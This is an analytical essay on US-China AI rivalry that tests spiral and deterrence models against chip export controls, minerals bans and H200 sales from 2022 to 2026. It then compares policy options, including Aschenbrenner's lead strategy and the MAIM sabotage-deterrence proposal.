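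Motives matter less in offensive realism. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be certain of one another's intentions and have no one to call on for help. The safest position is to be much stronger than everyone else, so even a cautious state will seek dominance if it can do so without too great a sacrifice. On this view, a government does not have to be greedy to want an unlimited lead, and reassurance would not change that. Qian's interviews in Washington fit the theory well.

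A theory that expects every great power to seek dominance cannot easily explain why they go about it so differently. It has trouble explaining why China lets its companies give their best models away, or why the United States sells China advanced chips. A bid for dominance may also unite other states against the country that makes it, leaving that country less safe. Mearsheimer allows for such risks, but the prediction then depends on how leaders estimate them, so the analyst must still study particular governments.

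### What would change the judgement

On the evidence to November 2026, both governments look like insecure greedy states to some degree. Each fears the other's use of AI and also wants more than safety. Washington openly seeks continued primacy, while Beijing seeks control of Taiwan and a larger place in the world's economy and technology. Neither government's record shows a settled plan to rule the other. This judgement deserves moderate confidence for the United States and lower confidence for China, where far less of the internal debate is public.

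Several findings would shift it:

| Finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Beijing reserves a large share of China's chips for one secret AGI project | China has joined the race to AGI, from either motive |
| Chinese laboratories obtain plentiful chips and still put adoption first | The present emphasis is a choice and does not come from scarcity |
| The leading country accepts limits on itself that the other can verify | It values safety more than dominance |
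| Either country rejects limits that would keep it safe and that it could verify | It wants more than safety |
| Washington names a sufficient lead and eases its restrictions after reaching it | American fear has a limit, and policy can satisfy it |
| Either country threatens to withdraw its AI to win concessions unrelated to its defence | It wants AI dominance as a means of control |
| China attacks Taiwan with no move towards independence and no sign of an American breakthrough | Reassurance over AI would not have prevented the attack |

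Internal documents would be the most valuable evidence, but analysts should expect uneven access to them. American officials talk to reporters, testify to Congress and publish memoirs, so evidence of both fear and greed will accumulate faster about the US government than about China's. Having more evidence about one government does not show that it is the more dangerous of the two.

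## Testing the models against moves and replies since 2022

Since plans and speeches leave both governments' motives in doubt, an analyst can also look at how each responds when the other applies or eases pressure. The models predict different responses, though they overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. It helps to write the predictions down before looking at the record, because in hindsight almost any Chinese reply to an American export control can look like fear or ambition.

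### What each model predicts

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After pressure** | The target retaliates or builds up more than it had planned, and the first state then adds pressure | The target backs down, or at least makes no new demands | The target protests and looks for substitutes for what it can no longer buy |
| **After a concession** | Tension falls and the target eases something in return | The target takes what it can get, credits its own threats and demands more | The target keeps some means of retaliation |

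Jervis's deterrence model is mainly about concessions, and holds that weak resistance encourages an ambitious state. Its prediction about pressure, that firm resistance should discourage such a state, is an inference from that claim.

The most important prediction the models share is that each country will look for substitutes for what it buys from the other. Both a frightened government and an ambitious one would do this, so the search, like racing, doesn't help us choose between the models. China is looking for substitutes for American chips, and the United States for Chinese minerals. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that American officials call critical minerals a national security priority and urge other economies to rely less on China for them.

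Governments also impose restrictions to have something to trade. If ordinary bargaining explains the record, replies should be about as large as the moves that prompted them, have expiry dates, and disappear when the two sides reach a deal, even if neither side's fear or ambition has changed.

The ratings below are rough. Evidence "weakly" favours a model if it is about one and a half times as likely under that model as under the other, and "moderately" if it is about three times as likely. An analyst who starts at even odds would give the favoured model a 60 per cent probability after one weak piece of evidence, or 75 per cent after one moderate piece.

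### Chip controls and the minerals ban, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the United States sharply restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American officials described the aim as narrow. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said Washington was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, later said the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic modernisation.

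Many observers thought the controls went well beyond the military and intelligence concerns that Washington had cited. Kot quotes one analyst who expected economic costs "well out of proportion" to those concerns. A semiconductor expert said that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. Chinese officials could have reached the same view without being unusually suspicious.

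Washington tightened the controls in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the new rules as closing loopholes and mentions press reports that updates would follow at least once a year. In December 2024 another package restricted more chipmaking tools. It also added companies from across China's semiconductor supply chain to the Entity List, a US export blacklist, according to The Cairo Review.

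In August 2023, ten months after the original controls, China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. It responded much faster in December 2024. Washington announced a package of chip curbs on 2 December, and the next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the curbs. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so American buyers would struggle to replace Chinese gallium.

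China's moves in this exchange fit the spiral model well, because its retaliation against American pressure became faster and harsher. The American moves fit less well. In a spiral, Washington would have tightened its controls because Chinese retaliation looked hostile, but the 2023 rules were a response to China's continuing ability to buy and make powerful chips. Washington might have issued them even if Beijing had never retaliated. China's ban also resembled the American controls closely enough that it could have been a bargaining move, so the exchange is only weak evidence for the spiral model.

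### The 2025 trade war and truce

President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, and two days later China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. Later that month, Washington banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The rare-earth controls were therefore a response to the tariffs and could not have been a reply to the H20 ban. An analyst who counts every Chinese minerals restriction as a reaction to AI policy will overstate the technology spiral.

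The autumn exchange is clearer. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which those companies hold at least a 50% stake. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) quotes a lobbyist for American technology firms who warned that the firms would spend their time tracking down ownership records. On 9 October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls.

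Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month and agreed to a truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, suspended the ownership rule for a year. China suspended its October measures and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the same period.

The United States was the target of pressure here as much as China was. The Straits Times credits Beijing's export controls with helping make Washington back down. Under the spiral model, the United States should have hardened its position. The deterrence model's prediction about pressure fits better, but China compromised at the same time, so the episode is as much evidence that firmness works on Beijing as that it works on Washington. The simplest explanation is that each government had shown it could hurt the other, and both preferred to stop.

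The deterrence model also predicts that an ambitious China, having won a concession by threats, would use the same threats to demand more over the following year. There is little evidence that it did. American officials complained repeatedly that Chinese magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller volumes than they had expected, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). That looks more like China holding on to leverage than making a new demand. The newspaper describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying the minerals.

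### A test of concessions: the H20 and the H200

Twice in 2025, the United States allowed chip sales to China that it had previously banned. These decisions are the closest thing in the record to a test of the effects of concessions.

The first case was Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington cleared for sale to China again in July 2025. Nvidia restarted production. That summer, China's internet regulator informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to pause new orders and summoned Nvidia's management over alleged security problems, according to Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales on its third-quarter earnings call, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

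In December 2025 Trump offered something much better. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and Chinese companies had nothing to match it. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use at home.
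- Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.
- The United States would collect a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

Beijing hesitated again, and officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Another proposal would have required buyers to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any because the firms pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026) adds that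 Beijing reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, which had to travel through American territory.

Two later reports show how wide the gap became between the AI chip sales Washington allowed and the imports China accepted. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) covers the American licences, and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* covers the shipments.

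| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Washington licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, which its records marked "Approved, not shipped" |
| May 2026 | Nvidia had delivered no H200s to the ten approved firms |
| July 2026 | Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could get limited quantities, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all |
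| Early November 2026 | Several large companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China |

So as late as July 2026, few H200s, if any, had reached Chinese data centres through approved sales under the concession. Sales picked up later, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of revenue from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. That revenue cannot include most of the Hong Kong stockpile, since that would imply a price of only $4,000 a chip.

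In this case the deterrence model wrongly predicts that China would take the H200s and demand Blackwells. Beijing turned most of the H200s away, and Nvidia, not Beijing, pressed Washington for permission to sell Blackwells.

Refusing the chips was also expensive. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier. A government determined to overtake the United States as fast as possible would probably have let the chips in.

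The closest thing to a rising demand came from companies. Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, suggested changes to the American sale conditions through Nvidia. This account comes from a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Nobody has established whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the changes, and it is normal for buyers to ask for easier terms.

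The same article reports that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on the American blacklist. This gives critics of the sales a more serious argument, because it is evidence that concessions can strengthen a rival's forces. That is a good reason to worry about concessions under either model, but the purchase does not show that this one made Beijing more ambitious.

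The spiral model does only somewhat better. A frightened state that receives a concession should feel safer and ease something in return, but Beijing did not relax its drive to replace American technology. Washington, however, had offered little reassurance. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials hoped the sales would slow China's progress towards chip independence, and supporters of the sales argued openly that they would keep Beijing dependent. Washington had also banned a weaker chip only eight months before the offer. A security-seeking buyer has good reason to refuse chips if the seller hopes they will keep it dependent and may soon cut off the supply.

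The H200 decision is therefore a fair test of whether concessions increase Chinese ambition, but not of whether reassurance reduces Chinese fear. It moderately favours the spiral model, mostly because the deterrence model's prediction failed. The main rival explanation is that Beijing was protecting its chipmakers from a superior foreign product, as governments with young industries often do. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

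### Copied models, a blocked purchase and restricted access

By 2026 the dispute had spread from chips to AI models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI claimed early in 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models, but did not publish evidence (Goldstein and Salib 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*). By May 2026 the White House was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and distillation was among its main complaints.

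Even if the accusation is entirely true, it is weak evidence of motive, because a company short of chips has a commercial reason to copy whether its government is frightened, greedy or indifferent. Goldstein and Salib observe that the claim about DeepSeek, if correct, casts doubt on whether Chinese laboratories can build state-of-the-art models unaided. Large-scale copying would then be a sign of how far behind they are, although the American officials who discover it are likely to see it as hostile.

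Beijing also guarded its own technology. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The decision resembles Washington's controls and screening of foreign investment, since both governments try to stop a rival from acquiring skills developed at home. It is hard to read as a reply to any particular American move.

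A spiral should have made relations worse after two such disputes. Instead, Trump and Xi met in Beijing that May and agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Agreeing to talk commits neither side to much, so this is only slight evidence against a spiral, and it doesn't support the deterrence model.

Foreign users lost access to Anthropic models in June 2026, probably because of a Commerce Department letter that extended export controls to advanced AI models and allowed their release only to specified partners. Under the letter, using a model remotely through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) counts as a controlled "release". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised companies, in 2009,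 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The Biden administration had already announced controls on the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew that framework that May.

The suspension is a poor test of Chinese behaviour. It affected America's allies as well as China, and Beijing lost little that it officially had, because Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. It is more informative about American behaviour. On 31 May Washington had also issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences to buy advanced chips, though officials told Quartz (2026) that this requirement dated from 2023.

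The deterrence model is a weak fit for the United States in this period, though it may appear to fit from Beijing, since Washington asked for more while China eased its pressure by keeping its minerals ban suspended. Over the same months, Washington was licensing hundreds of thousands of H200s. American officials also had a reason independent of China to restrict powerful AI models. After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one purpose of the planned talks was to keep such models away from non-state actors.

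### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies had been getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring foreign data centres to get American approval before providing substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diversion. The rule exempts some commercial recommendation systems and gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

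Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole in existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the leaders' understandings, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A spiral starts this way, when a government is convinced that its rival has broken a promise and the rival is sure it has done nothing new.

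China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire, but on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets. Supporters of pressure can reasonably point out that Washington imposed one of its toughest controls and China did not immediately retaliate.

Several facts limit what this shows. The extension came only eight days after the rule, whereas China took ten months to restrict gallium after the first chip controls. The extension lasts two months, not a year. The ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force throughout, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next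 chip measure goes further, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Beijing also had reasons to wait that had nothing to do with respect for American firmness. It did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, and Xi wants calm abroad before the 2027 Party congress.

Chinese analysts blamed the rule more on particular agencies and factions in Washington than on Trump, whose administration had issued it soon after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. A government that thinks its rival is divided has less reason to see a hostile act as proof of fixed hostility. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option.

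The exchange weakly favours the deterrence model for now. Retaliation in 2027, after enforcement begins to hurt, would reverse that judgement.

On 25 November, the day after China's extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The tariffs came out of an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity that was already under way, and people familiar with the plan said they would not push total rates above those in existing deals. Both points weaken the case, which someone in Beijing could make, that this was the behaviour of an ambitious state that had just received a concession.

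### Could something else explain the pattern?

China wanted its own chip industry well before the October 2022 controls. It set up national semiconductor funds of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third was about as large as the first two together, which suggests that the controls sped up China's effort, but the funds were already growing. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said after the November rule that China's timeline for ending its reliance on American technology "has accelerated but hasn't changed".

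Fear could still be a cause. Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019, so only the first fund clearly predates serious American pressure on Chinese technology companies. Beijing's refusal of the H200s shows that its drive for self-reliance does not stop when Washington eases that pressure. Either American pressure did not cause the drive, or it convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American chips, and permission to buy one chip was not enough to change that. The record does not show which explanation is right, and they have very different implications for whether reassurance could still work.

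Trade bargaining has been part of almost every exchange since April 2025. The same truce covers tariffs, minerals and some export controls, and the same two leaders discuss all of them. In Shenzhen, days after the chip rule, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China may have shown restraint over chips to keep tariffs stable, and America may have made its H200 decision in exchange for minerals.

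Controls can also both slow a rival and provoke it, so evidence that they slow China does not count against the spiral model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented overseas computing supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The new rule would cut China's supply by 46 per cent if it closed both routes completely and by 23 per cent if it halved them. The think tank had expected the rented share to rise to nearly a third by the end of 2027 and the smuggled share to fall to 7 per cent. All these figures are uncertain because smugglers do not report their sales.

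Some effects appeared within weeks. Zhipu had planned to release its next model in November, but the new rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Chinese developers had been about six months behind their American rivals, and the gap may now widen, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Chinese suppliers cannot quickly make up the shortfall. The memory maker CXMT, for example, can use only about a fifth of the fast memory it produces for AI chips.

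Slowing a rival also makes its behavior harder to interpret. China may stay quiet because American firmness has deterred it, or because it still needs American technology and is waiting until it no longer does. Wong thinks Beijing wants to end that dependence within two or three years. If so, its real reply to the November rule could come after 2028, when few people will remember that the rule provoked it.

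With China as the target, the AI exchanges provide two pieces of evidence for the spiral model, one weak (the chip controls of 2022 to 2024) and one moderate (the H20 and H200), and one weak piece for the deterrence model (the November rule). Starting from even odds, these would make the spiral model about three times as likely as the deterrence model, or 75 per cent likely, if they were independent. But the truce influenced two of the three, so a figure nearer 65 per cent is easier to defend. This estimate compares only two explanations, and bargaining accounts for the truce and the expiry dates better than either.

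| Move | Reply | Model favoured | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022, tightened in 2023 and 2024 | China requires licences for gallium and germanium, then bans their export to the US | Spiral, weakly | Bargaining, with Washington closing loopholes |
| US tariffs, April 2025 | China controls seven rare earths | Spiral, weakly, but about trade more than AI | An ordinary trade war |
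| US ownership rule, September 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls, then both sides suspend their measures | Neither | Each side showed that it could hurt the other |
| US allows H20 and then H200 sales, July and December 2025 | China holds back most purchases and demands nothing better | Spiral over deterrence, moderately | Beijing protects its own chipmakers |
| US accusations of large-scale distillation, by May 2026 | The two leaders agree to talk about AI | Neither | Copying is commercial, and talks are cheap |
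| Meta tries to buy Manus | China blocks the purchase | Neither | Beijing keeps skills and technology at home |
| US restricts foreign access to advanced models, June 2026 | No clear Chinese reply | Neither | Washington wanted to keep powerful models from many kinds of user |
| US rule on rented chips, November 2026 | China protests, then extends its suspension of the minerals ban | Deterrence, weakly and provisionally | Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule |
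| China suspends its minerals ban, November 2025 | The US permits H200 sales, then tightens its rules on models and rented chips | Deterrence, weakly, with the US as the ambitious state | American domestic politics |

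## Choosing between pressure, reassurance and a mixture

The exchanges over chips and minerals since 2022 favour the spiral model over the deterrence model by roughly 65 to 35. Both governments look somewhat greedy as well as afraid. Neither can wait for better evidence before deciding, so each needs a policy that works tolerably well even if its view of the other is wrong.

### Policy for each type of rival

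If the rival is greedy and secure, the standard advice is to deter it. Van Evera's notes for MIT OpenCourseWare give the deterrence model's prescription as "Sticks are safer than carrots." In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) explains that if China and Russia were greedy, this advice would have the United States strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear, and use economic and political measures to weaken both countries.

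A rival that is insecure but not greedy needs to feel safer. Making it feel less secure is harmful because, as Glaser notes in his 1992 article, insecure states compromise less in disputes, are more confrontational in crises and have more reason to start a preventive war. Such a rival may still need deterring, but the threat should be no larger than deterrence requires.

A rival that is neither greedy nor afraid is best left alone. It doesn't need concessions, and the main mistake would be to threaten it until it becomes insecure.

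A state that is both insecure and greedy is the hardest to deal with, because pressure may check its ambition but adds to its fear, while a concession may calm its fear but tempts it to take more. The solution, where there is one, is to find ways to restrain and reassure it that don't undermine each other. The United States has long tried to do this over Taiwan. It says it does not support the island's formal independence, which addresses Beijing's fear, and sells Taiwan weapons that would make an invasion harder, which restrains Beijing's ambition. Beijing still objects to the weapons, so even a well-chosen mixture does not reassure completely.

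Defensive measures help most with such a state. Glaser points out that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even if a state adopts it alone. Better protection for power grids and hospital networks, for example, makes a country harder to coerce without helping it attack anyone. Few measures involving AI, however, are this clearly defensive.

Glaser also argues that a policy can change a rival by shifting power between groups inside it, as well as by changing its leaders' minds. In a note, he cites the political scientist Jack Snyder, who suggested that talks on conventional arms could help civilians gain a larger role in Soviet defence policy. Pressure could instead strengthen the officials who most want to expand. But outsiders know so little about the factions in Beijing that a policy designed to help one would be largely guesswork.

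### Choosing what to concede

Van Evera's other conditions (whether the rival's claim is legitimate, how strong the rival is, and whether the concession would add to its power) help a government decide which concessions to make, but they often conflict. China has a reasonable claim to buy technology for civilian use, but advanced chips are a cumulative resource that would strengthen it in later disputes. Beijing sincerely believes in its claim to Taiwan and may see firmness as an injustice, but control of the island would add a great deal to its power.

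Letting Chinese companies use American models remotely would give away less than selling them chips. Chinese hospitals and factories would benefit, and Washington could cut off access if relations broke down, which would also make the offer less reassuring to Beijing. Most concessions over AI involve this trade-off, because those that are easy to withdraw are safer to make but less reassuring to the other side.

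The timing of a concession affects whether it looks like weakness. After the truce of October 2025, Beijing had good reason to believe that its rare-earth controls had made Washington back down. An American concession made just after another Chinese threat would look like a reward for the threat. The same concession made during a quiet period, in exchange for something, would be less likely to teach Beijing that threats work. Beijing faces the same problem when it eases its minerals controls soon after an American tariff or chip rule.

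Abrupt changes of policy carry a further risk, because a rival used to concessions may take sudden firmness as an unprovoked attack. Van Evera observes in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) that appeasement can itself lead to a spiral, so the two models overlap here.

### An illustration of choosing under doubt

Suppose a government does not know whether its rival is greedy or security-seeking. It can apply pressure, offer reassurance, or combine a limited amount of each. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers mean greater losses.

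| Policy | Loss if the rival seeks security | Loss if the rival is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressure** | 6 | 2 |
| **Reassurance** | 1 | 10 |
| **Mixture** | 3 | 4 |

If *g* is the probability that the rival is greedy, the expected losses are 6 − 4*g* for pressure, 1 + 9*g* for reassurance and 3 + *g* for the mixture. Reassurance therefore has the lowest expected loss when *g* is below 0.25, the mixture when *g* is between 0.25 and 0.6, and pressure when *g* is above 0.6.

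If there is a 35 per cent chance that the rival is greedy, the mixture has an expected loss of 3.35, compared with 4.15 for reassurance and 4.6 for pressure. The mixture is never the best policy for a rival whose type is known, but its loss is never more than 2 points above that of the best policy. By comparison, pressuring a security-seeking rival results in a loss 5 points above the best policy's, and reassuring a greedy one results in a loss 8 points above it.

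The answer depends heavily on the losses:

| Change to the losses | Reassurance is best | Mixture is best | Pressure is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 25% | 25% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Reassuring a greedy rival costs 20 | Below 11% | 11% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Reassuring a greedy rival costs 6 | Below 50% | 50% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Pressing a security-seeking rival costs 12 | Below 25% | 25% to 82% | Above 82% |
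| The mixture costs 1 more against either rival | Below 37.5% | 37.5% to 40% | Above 40% |

A loss of 20 might represent a concession that helps a greedy rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a loss of 6 a concession that the government can quickly reverse. The loss from pressing a frightened rival could be 12 if the pressure provoked a reckless race or a preventive attack. People who expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage should probably raise both the 10 for conceding to a greedy rival and the 6 for pressing a frightened one. With losses of 20 and 12, the mixture is best from 11 to 82 per cent, provided that its own losses stay the same.

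The last row shows that this condition is hard to meet. If the mixture works even slightly worse than the government expected, it is the best choice only within a range of 2.5 percentage points. A government whose agencies contradict each other may do better with a simpler policy.

A third type of rival is both greedy and insecure. Suppose a government loses 7 if it pressures this rival, 8 if it reassures it and 5 if it uses the mixture. Glaser observes that the best policy toward such a rival can be the same as when the government is unsure which model applies. But better intelligence would help much more when the government is unsure. At *g* = 0.35, a government that learned its rival's type before choosing could expect to lose only 1.35. Against a rival it already knows to be greedy and insecure, it would still lose 5.

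### Keeping a lead and bargaining from it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States and its allies should keep a healthy lead on the way to superintelligence, then offer China a deal once it was clear they would win. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the winners would not interfere in its affairs. The lead would also give American developers time to slow down when their systems became dangerous, a point Dario Amodei has stressed more recently.

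The plan relies mainly on pressure, with reassurance at the end. Glaser describes the general approach, in which a state trying to compel a rival might first make the rival less secure, then promise relief if it meets certain demands. This works only if the rival believes the promise.

An American promise would be hardest to believe late in the race, when the plan most depends on it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it after it gained a decisive advantage, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. China could still punish a broken promise early in the race, but it might refuse a deal then because it hoped to catch up. By the time it wanted the deal, it might have no way to enforce it.

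Delaney considers a safeguard in which American developers would write into their models' rules that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint. He also suggests that crushing China might not be worthwhile for the United States even with a decisive advantage, since it would lose trade and might still face some surviving nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would be taking a serious risk if they relied on the United States to reach that conclusion.

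Supporters of the strategy also say things about winning that make the promise harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's claim that those who have superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those who don't, and Amodei's hope that superior AI could bring an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They argue that such writing gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

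A lead can still be worth having. Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a build-up can be a state's best policy if its security environment requires one, even at the risk of war, but that a build-up poorly matched to that environment makes the state less secure. By that standard, a lead that gives American developers a known number of months for safety work is defensible. A lead without a limit is much harder to defend, because nobody can say when it has served its purpose, and Qian found that officials and experts in Washington had no clear figure in mind. The strategy therefore works better as insurance against a greedy China than as a way to reach a deal with a frightened one.

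### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that any great power would interfere if a rival were building superintelligence, perhaps by covertly degrading training runs or, in the extreme, by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think governments should make the standoff more stable by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing red lines (actions that would provoke sabotage), and letting each other verify what they are doing.

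MAIM is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely on their own. A recursion could give one country a decisive lead or produce a system that nobody controls. Either outcome would threaten even a rival that only wants to be safe. Unlike Jervis's deterrence model, MAIM therefore doesn't assume a greedy adversary. Its greatest danger is a spiral, because it uses threats to manage fear.

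Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country would lose its programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country and trying to build it costs 5. If sabotage destroys the programme and does no other harm, the country should give up only if sabotage is more than 95 per cent likely to succeed. If sabotage also does damage worth 50 elsewhere, the threshold falls to about 63 per cent. A more destructive threat deters better, but it is also more likely to start a war and therefore harder to believe.

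Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose a less dangerous route to the same goal. This reply is reasonable, but it defends a policy with a more modest aim than stopping the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently.

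Another objection, made in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a government could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a rival that was doing nothing unusual. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes a possible "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival noticed could also prevent the rival's attack, so the threat of attack might fail in the case it was designed for.

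Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the move from recursion to superintelligence taking months or years, which leaves time to act. They add that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals have not tested exactly where that line is. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout across the United States would be obvious, while AI research becomes automated gradually and mostly in private. For example, Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose sharply in 2026 without crossing any line that Beijing could have seen.

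In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that deterrence with AI differs from nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor knowledge of who carried out an attack, because it disrupts dangerous projects before they succeed. Yet they also say that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor signal, because the victim has to guess who sent it and what would satisfy them.

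Their treatment of defences is the weakest part of the argument. They say that a rival that fortifies its AI projects while refusing transparency and negotiations has amply confirmed its belligerent intentions. But a frightened state would do the same, especially after several attacks on its data centres. Treating such defences as proof of aggression is the mistake that drives escalation in the spiral model. *Against racing to AGI* identifies another problem. If AI projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

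*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, examines what MAIM would need to work as deterrence. It compares MAIM to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. This kind of enforcement needs a stage of AI progress that other countries can detect and interrupt in time.

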